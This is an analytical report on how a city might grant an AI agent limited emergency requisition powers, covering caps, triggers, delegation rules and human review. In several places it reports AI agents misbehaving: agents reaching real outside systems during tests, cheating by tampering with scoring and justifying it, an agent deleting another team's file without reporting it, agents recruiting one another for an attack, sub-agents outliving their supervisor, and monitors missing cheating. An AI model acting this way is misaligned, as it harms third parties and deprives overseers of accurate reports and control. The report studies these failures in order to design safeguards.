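METR also worked under tight limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine. The seven questions the two organisations agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The LessWrong critics still objected that an investigation on those terms wasn't truly independent.

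Other developers' tests also reached real systems that summer, though on a much smaller scale. Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in three cases among 141,006 test runs. An outside firm had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet, and Claude had been told it was offline. A Gemini model logged into three outside systems, apparently because it took them for part of the test. These agents misjudged the limits of their authority. An agent could make the same mistake in a flood if the city's stock list included a pump depot that belonged to the county.

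### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Agents also break rules on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on such tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

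In one example that closely resembles requisition, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Like the flood city's planners, the other team was displaced, but in this case the agent had no right to displace it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 opportunities |
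|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Almost certain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Almost certain |

The last column assumes that opportunities are independent and equally risky. Gray Swan similarly argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. An agent ordering goods and clearing a cluster could plausibly meet twenty in one night.

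The low cheating rates at the top of the ranking are still good news, because they show that a capable agent doesn't have to cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon also did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the two may differ in more than age. A city choosing an agent would gain a great deal just by avoiding the worst models.

Telling an agent not to cheat may not stop it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, says agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning. It cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. These rationales could help a reviewer who reads the reasoning, but agents often use them to present the cheating as a legitimate way to solve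 the problem.

Measured rates can also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its evaluations, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Why a good average can mislead

A low average can hide a high rate in one situation. Across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, an average of 0.8% could come from a model that never cheats in 24 of them and cheats one time in five in the other. If that scenario resembled a flood, the average would greatly understate the city's risk during one.

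High accuracy on routine orders can hide emergency failures in the same way. Suppose the flood agent places 10,000 routine orders a year and gets 99.9% of them right, but gets five of its ten emergency claims wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 99.85%. The city could measure emergency claims separately, but at ten a year, it would take thirty years to collect the roughly 300 error-free claims needed to be reasonably confident that the true error rate was below 1%.

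Simulated floods would produce results much faster than real ones, provided that the simulations were realistic. Vending-Bench 2 runs each model five times, but an agent that handled five simulated floods perfectly could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

#### Many copies, one mistake

Suppose fifty cities use the same flood agent, and each agent has a 2% chance of ordering twelve pumps on a night when there is no flood. If the errors are independent, an average of one city a night makes the mistake, and more than five almost never do. If every copy instead reacts identically to the same faulty regional forecast, all fifty cities make the mistake on two nights in 100, and none do on the other nights. The average is still one city a night, but the hire firms sometimes receive orders for 600 unnecessary pumps at once, and any city with a real flood would have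 to compete with those orders.

Using one copy to check another has the same weakness. Two independent checks that each miss 2% of errors would together miss 0.04%, but if the second copy misses the same errors as the first, they could still miss 2%.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI manager called Seymour Cash was supposed to impose financial discipline on another AI agent, Claudius, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Neither agent saw anything wrong with a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. That is plausible, but Anthropic reports no comparison with a manager based on a different model.

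The Hugging Face investigation had a similar problem. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One agent described a deceptive action against Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. METR had the description reviewed by a second agent, which suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR found no specific evidence that either agent had done this on purpose.

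A checker from a different developer would probably catch more errors, but if both models used data from the same broken river gauge, they could still both wrongly conclude that there was a flood.

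## What limits should be written into the grant of authority?

A broken river gauge can mislead every model that reads it, so the flood city has to limit the harm a mistaken agent can do as well as choose a good model. The best limits are ones that ordinary software can check without understanding floods, such as a maximum number of pumps, an expiry time or a list of hospitals. Whether a claim is "necessary" is much harder to check, and the city should leave that decision to a person wherever somebody else would bear the loss.

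### A grant for the flood city

The grant below keeps the council's cap of twenty pumps and $200,000 a night, and assumes the city has the legal power to place compulsory orders and take vehicles. The other figures are examples, which a real council should test against its own past floods.

| Clause | Terms | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep river water out of eight listed sites, including the substation. Each claim names the site and the forecast behind it. | Using flood powers for ordinary work or to fix the agent's own ordering mistakes | Seconds |
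| Trigger | Any two of these: the gauge passes four metres, the National Weather Service issues a flood warning, the mayor signs a declaration | False alarms | Minutes or hours if a source is late |
| Permitted resources | Compulsory claims on pumps, trucks and the city's cluster only. The agent may buy other goods from willing sellers. | Compulsory claims that the council never considered, such as on drivers' labour | None for listed items |
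| Protected users | Hospitals, dialysis clinics, the 911 centre, the waterworks and the fire service never give way | Causing worse harm than the flood would | A call to the supplier, and sometimes no pumps at all |
| Caps | Twenty pumps, three trucks, half the cluster and $200,000 a night, counted across all copies of the agent | Runaway and duplicate orders | None below the cap |
| Duration | No new claims after six hours. Urgent computing jobs also stop then unless an officer extends them. | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | None in a short flood |
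| Approval | The duty officer or a named deputy approves every pump order and every truck. The agent may spend $20,000 on fuel and clear a quarter of the cluster alone. | Bad judgment at other people's expense | Minutes if someone answers, and the whole night if nobody does |
| No self-renewal | The emergency manager may extend the grant once, for six hours. After that the council must vote. | An agent whose own forecast keeps its powers alive | A few minutes at each renewal |
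| Subdelegation | The agent may give helpers part of its remaining authority. They may not pass it on. | Long chains of agents that no official approved | Well under a second |
| Revocation | The duty officer, the mayor or the cluster's administrator may withdraw the grant at any time, with effect on every helper within ten minutes | A hijacked or malfunctioning agent | Frequent contact with a server, which a flood may cut off |

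Software can enforce only part of the purpose clause. It can refuse a claim that names no site, but it can't tell whether a named site is in danger. The clause does bar an agent from using emergency powers to undo its own mistakes. The café agent Mona did something similar but milder when it sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to fix its own errors.

The list of permitted resources can be short because it covers only compulsory claims. The agent can offer to buy anything else, such as sandbags, boats or portable lights, and a seller who thinks the request is odd can refuse. The spending cap limits how much money the agent can waste on these purchases.

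Writing protected users into a grant is harder than it looks. The agent can see that the hire firm has twelve pumps, but not that six are due at a hospital, so the firm has to check its order book against the city's list before it diverts any. An absolute rule can also harm the user it protects. If the substation powers the hospital, protecting the hospital's pumps might leave it without electricity. The hospital should therefore be able to waive its protection, but the agent should never waive it on the hospital's behalf.

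The council has less choice about approval than about the other clauses, because the law probably requires an official to approve compulsory claims that depend on a judgment of need. The council can name enough deputies that one can be reached at any hour, but this does not ensure that the deputy can judge an order well at two in the morning.

The duration clause is stricter than the rule for SPRUCE tokens, which let urgent jobs keep running after a session ended. It could stop the city's forecast ten minutes before it finishes, so the duty officer needs a warning before the six hours run out. Pumps already in a flooded street should stay there when the permission expires, but the agent can no longer claim more.

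### How often the trigger would be wrong

A detector that recognises 95% of emergency days and gives a false alarm on 1% of other days is not accurate enough to activate the agent's powers by itself. In a city with two emergency days a year, it would activate the powers correctly 1.9 times a year on average (2 × 0.95) and by mistake 3.63 times (363 × 0.01). Only about 34% of activations (1.9 of 5.53) would happen during real emergencies.

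Most alarms are false because ordinary days outnumber emergency days by about 180 to one. A better model would help, but even if the detector caught every emergency, only 36% of its alarms would be correct at the same false alarm rate.

Requiring confirmation from a second detector helps far more. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both will detect 90.25% of emergencies (0.95 × 0.95), and both will give a false alarm on one ordinary day in 10,000. About 98% of activations are then real, but the city misses 9.75% of emergencies instead of 5%.

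| Rule | Real activations a year | False activations a year | Share that are real | Average time between missed emergency days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.90 | 3.63 | 34% | 10 years |
| Both of two detectors | 1.81 | 0.04 | 98% | 5 years |
| Either of two detectors | 2.00 | 7.22 | 22% | 200 years |
| At least two of three detectors | 1.99 | 0.11 | 95% | 69 years |

The flood city's grant uses the last rule, which catches more emergencies than a single detector and still removes nearly all the false alarms. Access-control software can express such a rule. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorising AI agents, includes delegations that take effect only under stated conditions and others that need approval from a set number of people in a group.

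#### Why independence is hard to get

The last three rows of the table assume that the detectors never share a cause of error. If the second detector gave a false alarm on just one in ten of the days when the first one did, 83% of activations under the "both" rule would be real, down from 98%. If it did so on half of those days, 50% would be real.

The flood city's three sources probably share some causes of error. The Weather Service may use the same gauge in its river forecasts. The mayor may sign a declaration because the agent's forecast looks alarming, in which case the signature adds little new evidence. Debris from one storm could also damage several gauges at once. The share of real activations is therefore likely to be below 95%, but estimating how far below would require years of records from all three sources.

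Those records would accumulate slowly. Over ten years the city would have about twenty emergency days. A detector that catches 95% of emergencies would miss one of them on average, and a detector that catches 90% would miss two. That difference is too small to show which detector the city has. False alarm rates are much easier to measure, because every dry day provides a test.

Some false alarms would be deliberate. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, theorizes that agents that decide for themselves when to act need less evidence as urgency rises, much as people do. Anyone who fakes urgency therefore makes such an agent easier to trigger. Ferreira would have an agent treat a message as an instruction only if it can authenticate the sender, however official the wording. In the flood city, the mayor's declaration would need a digital signature, so a caller who merely sounds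 like the mayor couldn't activate anything. The mayor would have to keep the signing device within reach all season.

The city could also set different triggers for different powers. One detector might be enough to let the agent ask suppliers what they have in stock, since three or four false alarms a year would only lead to a few unnecessary phone calls. Taking trucks should require at least two sources as well as the officer's approval.

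### How software enforces the limits

Another program has to refuse any order that breaks these limits, and the agent must have no way to change that program. Putting the limits in the agent's instructions wouldn't be enough, because agents sometimes ignore instructions and attackers can plant new ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is working on how to do this. Its project began with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST followed up with a blog post listing ten principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

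Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles that give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and the system keeps what the agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". It acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle, so the flood city couldn't simply buy a product that meets them all.

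#### One pump order, step by step

The most detailed design for checking single transactions comes from a company that sells such a system, ChainIT. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe it mainly for payments, and all five authors are ChainIT executives. Their paper explains an architecture and doesn't show that it works in practice, but the steps are sensible and would suit a pump order:

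1. The flood agent proves its identity with its own cryptographic key and proposes an order for twelve pumps.
2. An authorisation server, which contains no AI model, checks the proposal against the grant. If it passes, the server reserves twelve of the twenty pumps under the cap.
3. The duty officer sees the exact order and approves it. The server ties the approval to a digest, a short code calculated from the order's details. Changing twelve pumps to fifteen would produce a different code, and the approval would no longer match.
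4. The server issues a credential that works once, for this order only, and expires within minutes.
5. The system that sends the order to the hire firm checks the credential and uses it up. The server then records the twelve pumps as claimed.

The reservation in the second step prevents two copies of the agent from claiming against the same balance. Suppose the agent has claimed twelve pumps and can claim eight more. Two copies check the balance at the same moment, and each orders eight. The city has now claimed twenty-eight pumps, eight over the cap, although each order was within the balance its copy had read. If the server reserves the first eight before it answers the second copy, the second order fails.

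The agent never holds the city's bank details or a general power to place orders. Even if it reasons badly or follows an attacker's instructions, it cannot send an order that the server rejects. However, a foolish order within the limits, such as twelve pumps for a dry substation, would pass every automatic check in the list.

#### What the hire firm can verify

The hire firm needs protection too, since it may owe the builder money if the order turns out to be invalid. A typed name on the order doesn't prove what sent it, for whom, or with what permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that anyone who deals with an agent should be able to verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for the specific action.

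Many agents now operate websites through their user's own account, which makes such checks impossible because the website can't distinguish the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing this impersonation with access tokens that identify both the person who delegated the authority and the agent. The flood city's orders would then name both the duty officer and the flood agent, and a reviewer could tell which of them sent each order.

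Online shops similarly need to know whether a customer authorised what an agent is buying. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for this. A customer who wants to be present for the purchase signs a mandate for the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs a mandate in advance that describes what the agent may buy and under what conditions. The first kind resembles the duty officer's approval of a particular pump order, and the second the agent's $20,000 fuel allowance. Neither is enough for a compulsory claim, because a shopper's mandate shows that the buyer agreed, but the hire firm also has to know that the city may override the builder.

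### Passing authority to other agents

A flood agent may create helpers, such as one to find pumps and another to plan routes for the trucks. The basic rule for these sub-agents is containment. Ferreira states it as a condition on every act of delegation: whatever the receiving agent may do must lie within what the delegating agent granted. If A stands for the set of permitted actions, then

A(sub-agent) ⊆ A(delegator)

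where the symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of". *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves the obvious extension by induction. If the rule holds at every link, the last agent in a chain can do no more than the first, however long the chain is.

Actions are only part of a grant. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, applies the same rule to the scope, budget and end time of each delegation. Suppose the flood agent lets a helper order up to eight pumps within twenty kilometres until four in the morning. The helper can't order a truck, a ninth pump or anything after four. If it needs more, it must get a new grant from someone with the authority to issue one.

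*DelegateGuard* (2026), another design, also limits purpose and depth. Depth is the number of further times that agents can pass authority on, and it must fall with each delegation. The flood agent would start with a depth of one and its helpers would have zero, so they couldn't create helpers of their own. The software rejects a grant that is too wide before the new agent starts work, so it doesn't have to rely on that agent's restraint.

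The subset rule alone doesn't stop an agent from exceeding a shared total by creating more helpers. If the flood agent has twenty pumps left under its cap and gives three helpers ten each, every helper's share is within the agent's own limit, but together they can order thirty. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the parent agent has left.

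When a helper sends the cluster a request, the cluster needs to check the whole chain. Under *AgentCap* (2026), the software works back from the helper to the original grant, checking at each link that the signature is genuine, that the authority has only narrowed and that nobody has revoked it. It doesn't accept an earlier check as proof that the chain is still valid.

#### What containment can't contain

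Limits on a helper's credentials don't control what other agents tell it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which examines how organisations share data with each other's agents, describes this gap in its own design. A parent agent can look up restricted information and paste it into a helper's instructions. If the flood agent is allowed to see which residents depend on oxygen machines at home, it could pass their addresses to a helper that isn't allowed to look them up.

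A helper that may not claim trucks could also persuade the flood agent to claim them, much as OpenAI's agents recruited one another for the attack on Hugging Face. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Biometric Update notes that stopping one requires combining several of NIST's principles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking, at every privileged action, that the person or body the agent acts for (its principal) currently approves the action. The flood agent would then need the duty officer's approval for the trucks no matter which agent had suggested claiming them.

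Revoking a grant may not stop every agent acting under it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a supervising agent that is shut down while its sub-agents keep running, invisible and ungoverned. Short-lived credentials limit this danger because sub-agents must renew them regularly. If the server stops renewing ten-minute credentials, every sub-agent loses its authority within ten minutes, whereas six-hour credentials would let a sub-agent that had lost contact continue for up to six hours.

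But a network failure has the same effect as revocation. If the flood cuts the line to the authorisation server at three in the morning, even an honest agent with ten-minute credentials loses its authority by ten past. The city might allow one exception, letting the agent clear jobs from a quarter of the cluster in its own building for up to two hours without contact. Nobody could stop it remotely during that time, but the city could tolerate most mistakes if the scheduler suspends the displaced jobs instead of killing them.

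### Emergencies that nobody listed

Any list of sites and resources will omit something. A flood might carry fuel tanks into the water intake, and the city might need floating barriers that only a private marina owns. An agent that may requisition only pumps, trucks and processors can offer to buy the barriers, but it can't take them if the marina refuses. The FEMA official who said he overrode headquarters during the Texas floods faced a similar conflict between a written limit and what was needed that night.

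For property that isn't on the list, such as the barriers, the council could let the agent propose a claim and require a senior official to authorise it. Hospitals have long experience with this kind of exception. It is a better solution than a general power over "any other property necessary to protect life", which would also cover the barriers but would remove most of the limits the list sets, because the agent would judge what was necessary.

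#### Breaking the glass

Hospital software normally restricts which patient records each staff member can open. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need a restricted record immediately, so many systems have a "break-glass" function that overrides the restrictions. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions: the clinician must give a justification, the software logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

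In practice, staff may use the exception routinely. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic records and found that staff used exceptions too often and too widely to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the stated reasons were standard or uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

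Emergency access is used much less often in Australia's national health record system, but the national audit office (ANAO) still found serious problems. Monthly uses rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, about 0.1% of all access to the system. Only 8.2% of those uses involved a record whose owner had set extra access controls, so the rest had nothing to override. The agency in charge asked for an explanation every time. Some organisations never replied and some replies suggested a breach of the law, but the agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator.

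By 2022 health workers were using the emergency access function 6,557 times a year. The privacy regulator surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies that had used it that year, and 272 responded at least in part. In OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, 65% of those who answered the question said their organisation hadn't used the function, although the official logs showed that it had. Only 28% of respondents recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. The survey left out public hospitals, where practice may differ.

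Written policies didn't fix the poor record-keeping. In the Australian survey, 89 respondents had a policy of recording each use, and almost half of them admitted they didn't follow it. More review is possible where an organisation makes it someone's job. Hixny, a company that lets healthcare providers exchange records, says in *User Audits* that it reviews every emergency access request, though it gives no figures there for what it finds.

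Too many barriers can also cause problems. Some American health systems put a break-glass step on all their employees' records. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* argues that limiting the step to the records of employees who ask for it would make treatment more efficient. Clinicians who see the same warning on every colleague's record may also stop reading it.

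The flood city has reason to be stricter than the hospital, because taking the marina's barriers deprives the marina of them, whereas opening a record doesn't take it away from anyone. The city might allow three unlisted claims in each flood, with a senior official's approval for each and a one-hour limit on using it. That is few enough for a person to review every claim. If the agent asked for marina barriers in two successive floods, the council could add them to the list. Rostad and Edsberg similarly found that the informative reasons in the hospital's log were a useful starting point for meeting the same needs without using exceptions.

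The cap of three exceptions would eventually be wrong too. In a flood that broke several unlisted things at once, the city would need a fourth. An official would then have to requisition the property under the city's ordinary emergency powers, without the agent, which would be slower but still lawful.

### Authority that adapts to performance

Fixed limits are the same for a new agent and a proven one. The city could instead cap the agent at four pumps at first and raise the cap as its record improved, as an employer might do with a new buyer.

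Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, gives a mathematical version of this idea. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a process that it has already validated:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α sets how much the AI's recommendation counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the city's standing flood plan calls for six pumps, the agent recommends twelve and α is 0.5, the city orders nine. Dixon's method keeps updating α based on the AI's measured reliability and the risk of the decision, and gives little weight to the AI's reported confidence. This matters for the flood city because an agent with a faulty gauge could still report high confidence.

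Dixon compared the method with five simpler ones in simulations. It scored best by the paper's own measure of governance when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved straight back towards the reference process did better. Dixon also replayed historical market data, but investing is an easier test than emergency requisition because markets provide new results every day and an investor can usually follow part of a recommendation. The flood city has only two emergency days a year and must either take a truck or leave it.

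The main objection to raising the agent's powers automatically is that emergencies are too rare to provide much data on its performance. Routine fuel orders would provide plenty of data, but an agent can have an excellent record on those and still fail in a flood. Automatic increases also create a security problem, because an agent that gains authority from a higher score has a reason to tamper with that score. Some agents already tamper with scoring when they have much less to gain.

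Letting authority fall automatically is far safer. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the most that an agent may do under its delegation from what it may do at a given moment, which can be less but never more. The council's twenty pumps would be the upper limit. If two gauges disagreed, or the agent's last three forecasts had been badly wrong, the authorisation server could lower the current limit to ten until a person had investigated. Ferreira would similarly let an agent learn to act better within its limits but require explicit approval for any change to them.

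A drawback of this arrangement is that a false alarm in March could halve the agent's cap just before a real flood in April. If that flood needed fifteen pumps, the duty officer would have to order the last five, which would cause a modest delay if the officer were awake. The server should therefore notify the officer as soon as it lowers a cap, so that the officer doesn't first learn of the shortfall during the flood.

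It is also unclear how much the city would gain from giving the agent more freedom. Trumpler and colleagues tested AI agents in the beer distribution game, a standard simulation in which a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order. Overall, more autonomy was only weakly linked to a company's costs. Companies near the factory end benefited from it, while those near the customer did worse. The flood city is a final buyer, so its position is closer to the shop's, but the game can't show how much harm an hour's delay would do at the substation.

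## Can people supervise and stop requisitions made at machine speed?

Under the flood city's grant, the duty officer approves every pump order and truck. One person can do that because the city makes only a handful of compulsory claims a night. A state agency running one agent for hundreds of towns would face far more. People can still supervise at that volume if they read a small share of the claims and have planned how to stop the rest. The main weakness is that tired reviewers miss bad orders, and automated checkers miss some too.

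### Sixty reviewers or three

Suppose the state agency's AI agent issues 1,200 orders an hour, and a person needs three minutes to review one. Reviewing every order would take 60 people working without a break. Reviewing only the riskiest 5%, or 60 orders an hour, would take three people.

Three reviewers would be too few in practice, because orders arrive unevenly and a team with no spare time never clears its backlog. With four, an order would wait about a minute and a half on average before review began, assuming that orders arrive at random and that most reviews are short but a few are long.

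The smaller team also needs a way to rank orders by risk before anyone reads them. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 orders are bad, and reviewers recognise two-thirds of the bad orders they read.

| Orders that people read | Minimum reviewers | Bad orders read | Bad orders stopped | Bad orders sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 60 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 60, with a perfect ranking | 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 60, with a ranking that finds 80% of the bad orders | 3 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
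| 60 at random | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 11.6 |

If requisitions were perfectly ranked for review, three people would do as well as sixty. But the obvious warning signs, such as a high price, a new supplier or low confidence from the agent, only catch errors that look unusual. A broken gauge could lead the agent to place hundreds of routine-looking orders with high confidence. An attacker could also split an order for twelve pumps into twelve orders for one pump, each too small to attract attention.

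The agency should therefore use part of its review time on orders picked at random. Reviewers might read 45 high-risk orders and 15 random ones an hour. They would stop very few mistakes by reading the random orders, but over several weeks they would learn which mistakes the ranking was missing.

### Four ways to supervise

A person can approve each requisition before it goes out, or have a fixed time to veto it. Reviewers can instead check a random sample, or watch the agent's overall behaviour and halt it when something looks wrong. The right choice depends mostly on whether the agency can undo the requisition.

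| Method | At 1,200 orders an hour | For claims the agency can undo | For claims it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Needs 60 reviewers | Usually too slow to be worth it | The safest choice, if the reviewer can judge the order |
| Ten-minute delay with a veto | 200 orders are pending at any time, and three reviewers can read 10 of them in ten minutes | Reasonable, if software points out the unusual orders | Risky, because unread orders go ahead |
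| Random sample of 60 | A 45% chance of seeing at least one bad order in an hour, if 1% are bad | Good for measuring the error rate | Finds the harm too late |
| Monitoring with power to halt | 200 orders go out if people take ten minutes to notice a fault | Good, if the agency can also reverse those 200 | Limits the damage but can't repair it |

General guidance on AI agents follows a similar pattern. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including purchases, and generally none for reversible ones. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) accepts a log and a later check for low-risk steps, but calls for a preview, confirmation or approval for high-impact ones. Requiring approval for every purchase seems too strict for a flood, since a city can store any diesel it doesn't need. Preempting a computing job may need approval even though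 it costs nothing, because the interrupted job can lose days of work.

A pump order also becomes harder to cancel as the night goes on. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests designing agents to prefer drafts and staged actions, which would give reviewers more time. For example, the agent could ask the firm to load the pumps at two o'clock but not to leave until half past. The city would get the pumps half an hour later, and the builder would still lose half an hour if the officer cancelled the order.

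AI companies are also moving away from asking people to approve everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. It also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. That may be sensible for someone watching one agent on a screen. It is less reassuring for an officer responsible for hundreds of claims, who can only interrupt the orders they notice.

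### Do reviewers notice bad orders?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. An officer makes an error of commission by approving pumps for a dry substation because the agent recommended them, and an error of omission by overlooking a flooded clinic because the agent never mentioned it. Reviewing the agent's orders can't prevent errors of omission, because no order exists for the clinic. To find such places, someone also has to look at the river and take calls from the public.

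Estimates of automation bias depend heavily on who is tested. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which US Military Academy cadets and members of the public did identification tasks with an AI system that sometimes gave wrong recommendations. After adjustment for other differences, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following a wrong recommendation (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Emergency staff are probably more like the cadets, so they may make this error less often than the public, but they would still make it sometimes.

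Studies of government decisions are more mixed. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared how people treated a prediction from an algorithm and an equivalent one from a human expert. They found no automation bias in the two experiments with members of the public (605 and 904 participants) or in the one with 1,345 civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over a government algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. The comparison also can't show whether people checked either kind of prediction well enough.

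A review of research on explaining AI decisions, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake or expertise in the task. When experts did work resembling their real jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. An experienced logistics officer may therefore do considerably better than the results from online workers suggest.

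During a flood, an officer taking phone calls at two in the morning would have a lot to think about and would find it harder to make corrections. Both problems would weaken the officer's supervision of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about.

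#### Approving what an agent asks for

In the closest experiment to a requisition queue, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI agent through a day of email, travel and spending (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

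| Permission system | Out-of-scope actions people approved, of those they saw |
|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 40% |
| An AI reviewer decides on some and asks about the rest | 46% |
| The person sets standing rules first | 67% |

The AI reviewer sent all seven out-of-scope actions to a person, as it should have, and people still approved nearly half of them. Standing rules did worst, mainly because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me" and then said yes when asked. Participants felt about equally in control under all three systems, so a city can't judge its safeguards by whether its officers feel in control.

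People who decided on every action took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action, far less than a three-minute review of each. But some may have approved actions because they wanted them, since 88% of the people in that group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The stakes were also imaginary, and late in recruitment Yan added participants only to the standing-rules group. The experiment is good evidence that asking a person isn't the same as enforcing a limit, but it gives little idea of how often a duty officer would approve the wrong truck.

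Giving people more time wouldn't solve the problem alone. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence barely changed between tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than what people want.

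Some changes could make review more useful:

- The officer could estimate how many pumps a site needs before seeing the agent's figure. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this kind of step reduced over-reliance.
- The screen could show the latest gauge reading and a photograph of the site beside the order. Explanations help when they make checking easier, but can otherwise increase over-reliance.
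- The agency could put a few deliberately wrong orders in the queue, and block them from going out, to measure how many its reviewers catch.

### The Minimal Oversight model

The reviewers' catch rate is one of the main quantities in a mathematical model that Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes for allocating scarce review. The model distinguishes the share of decisions that an agent gets right by itself, σ, from the share that is right after people correct its mistakes. If people review a fraction r of the agent's work and catch a fraction c of the errors there, then

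quality after review = σ + (1 − σ) × c × r

To reach a target quality p, reviewers must therefore read at least this fraction of the work:

r = (p − σ) / ((1 − σ) × c)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors, and the target accuracy is 80%. Reviewers would have to check 85% of the agent's decisions, which would take 52 people at 1,200 orders an hour. If the required share is above 100%, no amount of review is enough, and under the model the task should not be delegated with that design.

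A random 5% review achieves little. By the same formula, the agent would already have to be right 98.97% of the time to reach 99% with that catch rate, so the agency would be employing three people to gain 0.03 percentage points.

Azevedo then asks how much supervised work to give the agent in each type of task. Subject to an upper limit, the answer is proportional to

σ × √(σ(1 − σ))

which is highest when the agent is right 75% of the time. Suppose it gets 99% of fuel orders right, 75% of pump orders, and 20% of decisions about which building to evacuate. The formula gives pump orders about three times the weight of fuel orders and four times that of evacuation decisions. Review rarely finds errors in the fuel orders, while most evacuation decisions would need redoing anyway.

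The basic formula helps identify where review is useful, but it treats every error as equally harmful. A wrong claim on someone's truck is much worse than a wrong fuel order, so a city would need to weight errors by harm. The city would also lack good estimates of the agent's accuracy in rare emergencies.

#### Good reviewers can hide a bad agent

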